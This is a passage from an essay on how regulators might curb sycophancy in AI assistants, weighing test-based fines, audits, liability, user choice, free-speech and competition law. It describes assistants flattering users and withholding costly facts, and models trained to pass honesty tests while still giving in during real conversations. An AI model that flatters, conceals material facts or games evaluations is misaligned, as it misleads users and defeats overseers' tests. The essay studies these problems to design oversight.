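If the test fails 25% of agreeable assistants and 10% of candid ones, the fine must exceed 80 points, compared with 48 if it fails no candid ones. A test is likely to fail some candid assistants, because common measures of sycophancy also penalise considerate wording.

A limit on training assistants to increase how often users return would address the incentive itself. But it might not have stopped the HH version, because users also preferred its replies, and a company that couldn't use return rates could rely on such preferences instead. People also return to assistants that are useful, so a complete ban would discard evidence of quality.

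An auditor could instead look at how a company weighs such figures. LaMontagne suggests asking companies how they separate measures of accuracy from measures of satisfaction during training, and how much staff pay depends on user growth or daily messages per user. Outsiders would struggle to answer these questions, which is the best argument for giving auditors access to internal records.

Liability is suited to harms that are severe and easy to trace. The man with the dog-food plan could prove he lost $60,000, but he would also have to show that he would have dropped the plan if the assistant had mentioned the courier. A company worried about such cases might train its assistant to avoid judging business plans, which would protect the company but would not prevent his loss.

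Consumer-protection law works best when a company advertises its assistant as honest and its own tests show otherwise. This gives an advantage to companies that publish no rules or scores, since they make no promises that officials can enforce. A law requiring every provider to publish scores on the same tests would remove that advantage. Of these options, shared tests backed by audits seem the most promising, since they would cover ordinary flattery as well as the rare cases that end in court.

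### Users' choice and the meaning of honesty

A rule for all providers would override the preference of some people for an agreeable assistant. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users from every culture, and that users should have more control.

A rule could govern only what the assistant discloses and let the user choose its style. The man could have as much warmth and praise as he liked, as long as the assistant told him once about the $3 loss. This would restrict his choice very little. Letting users choose a style without requiring this disclosure would probably leave much of the flattery in place, because most people in the choice study picked the agreeable chatbot.

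Legislators could also let users turn off an assistant's objections by explicitly asking, as OpenAI does for truthfulness. But the people most drawn to flattery would be the most likely to ask, and a company could make asking very easy. An exemption for fiction and role-play is easier to defend, because the user isn't seeking advice.

Who should decide what counts as honest is harder to settle. OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes OpenAI's pilot studies, in which about 1,000 members of the public reviewed proposed rules. A government that defined honesty for every assistant would have more power than any one company.

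Even a simple case can be confusing. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user says a definition of the electoral college seems "kind of bad". One reply calls the definition great, and OpenAI labels that reply sycophantic even though it contradicts the user.

Regulators could avoid many of these disputes by testing whether an assistant is consistent. For example, they could use Naveed and Fain's test and limit how often an assistant sides with both people in the same quarrel. Regulators would not need to decide who was at fault.

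An assistant could pass the test by never giving a verdict, so testers would also have to count evasive answers. The test would miss an assistant that gave everyone the same bad advice, but testers can catch some of these cases by asking questions with known answers.

### Free speech and competition law

The US First Amendment limits government control over what companies publish. A law requiring assistants to reject particular opinions would probably be unconstitutional, and a general duty to tell the truth could let officials punish answers they dislike.

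American courts have not settled how far free-speech protection covers chatbots. The attorneys general cite a lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. In May 2025, at an early stage of that case, a federal judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Procedural rules are safer however the courts rule, because a government can require tests and records without dictating what a chatbot says. Companies might still challenge a duty to publish the test results.

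The companies could try to avoid legislation by agreeing on a standard among themselves, but rivals that jointly make their products less pleasant may break competition law, even if their aim is to protect users. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

An independent body that published scores and let each company decide how to respond would carry less legal risk than an agreement among the companies. Congress could also exempt joint discussions from competition law, as it did in 1990 when it gave television companies three years to discuss shared guidelines on violence.

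### Models that learn the test

A company can train its model to do well on a test without making it more candid in ordinary use. Guo and Wolfe released their evaluation, which lets outsiders check OpenAI's work but also lets any developer train on it. A model might learn to criticise a flawed haiku in a short test and still give in to a user ten messages into a conversation about a girlfriend.

Testers could keep some prompts secret, replace them regularly and use long conversations. They could also start tests from real conversations in which older models had given in to users, as Anthropic did, because these are harder to imitate than a list of short questions.

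A test that rewards only disagreement would produce assistants that disagree with everyone, so testers should include users who are right and count how often an assistant objects to them or refuses a good correction. In the dog-food case, an assistant should lose marks both for overlooking the courier's $14 charge and for rejecting the written offer of $8.

The most convincing test would be a randomised experiment that measures how often people accept each assistant's wrong advice. It would cost far more than running prompts through a model, so regulators might reserve it for the most popular assistants.

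### Users who leave for models outside the rule

All 13 companies that received the attorneys general's letter have American addresses, so a user could switch to a foreign assistant. People can also instruct an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, to agree with them. Some users tried to build substitutes for GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it.

Few people are likely to go to that much trouble. A foreign app that was as easy to install as ChatGPT would be a bigger threat, but a law can cover every service that people in a country use, as the EU's does. Apple and Google, which run the stores from which most people install apps, could also remove apps that broke the law.

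An honesty rule for the popular apps could still be worthwhile if some users left, because those who stayed would benefit. But the people most determined to find an agreeable assistant may also be the ones flattery harms most, and the rule would not protect them after they left.
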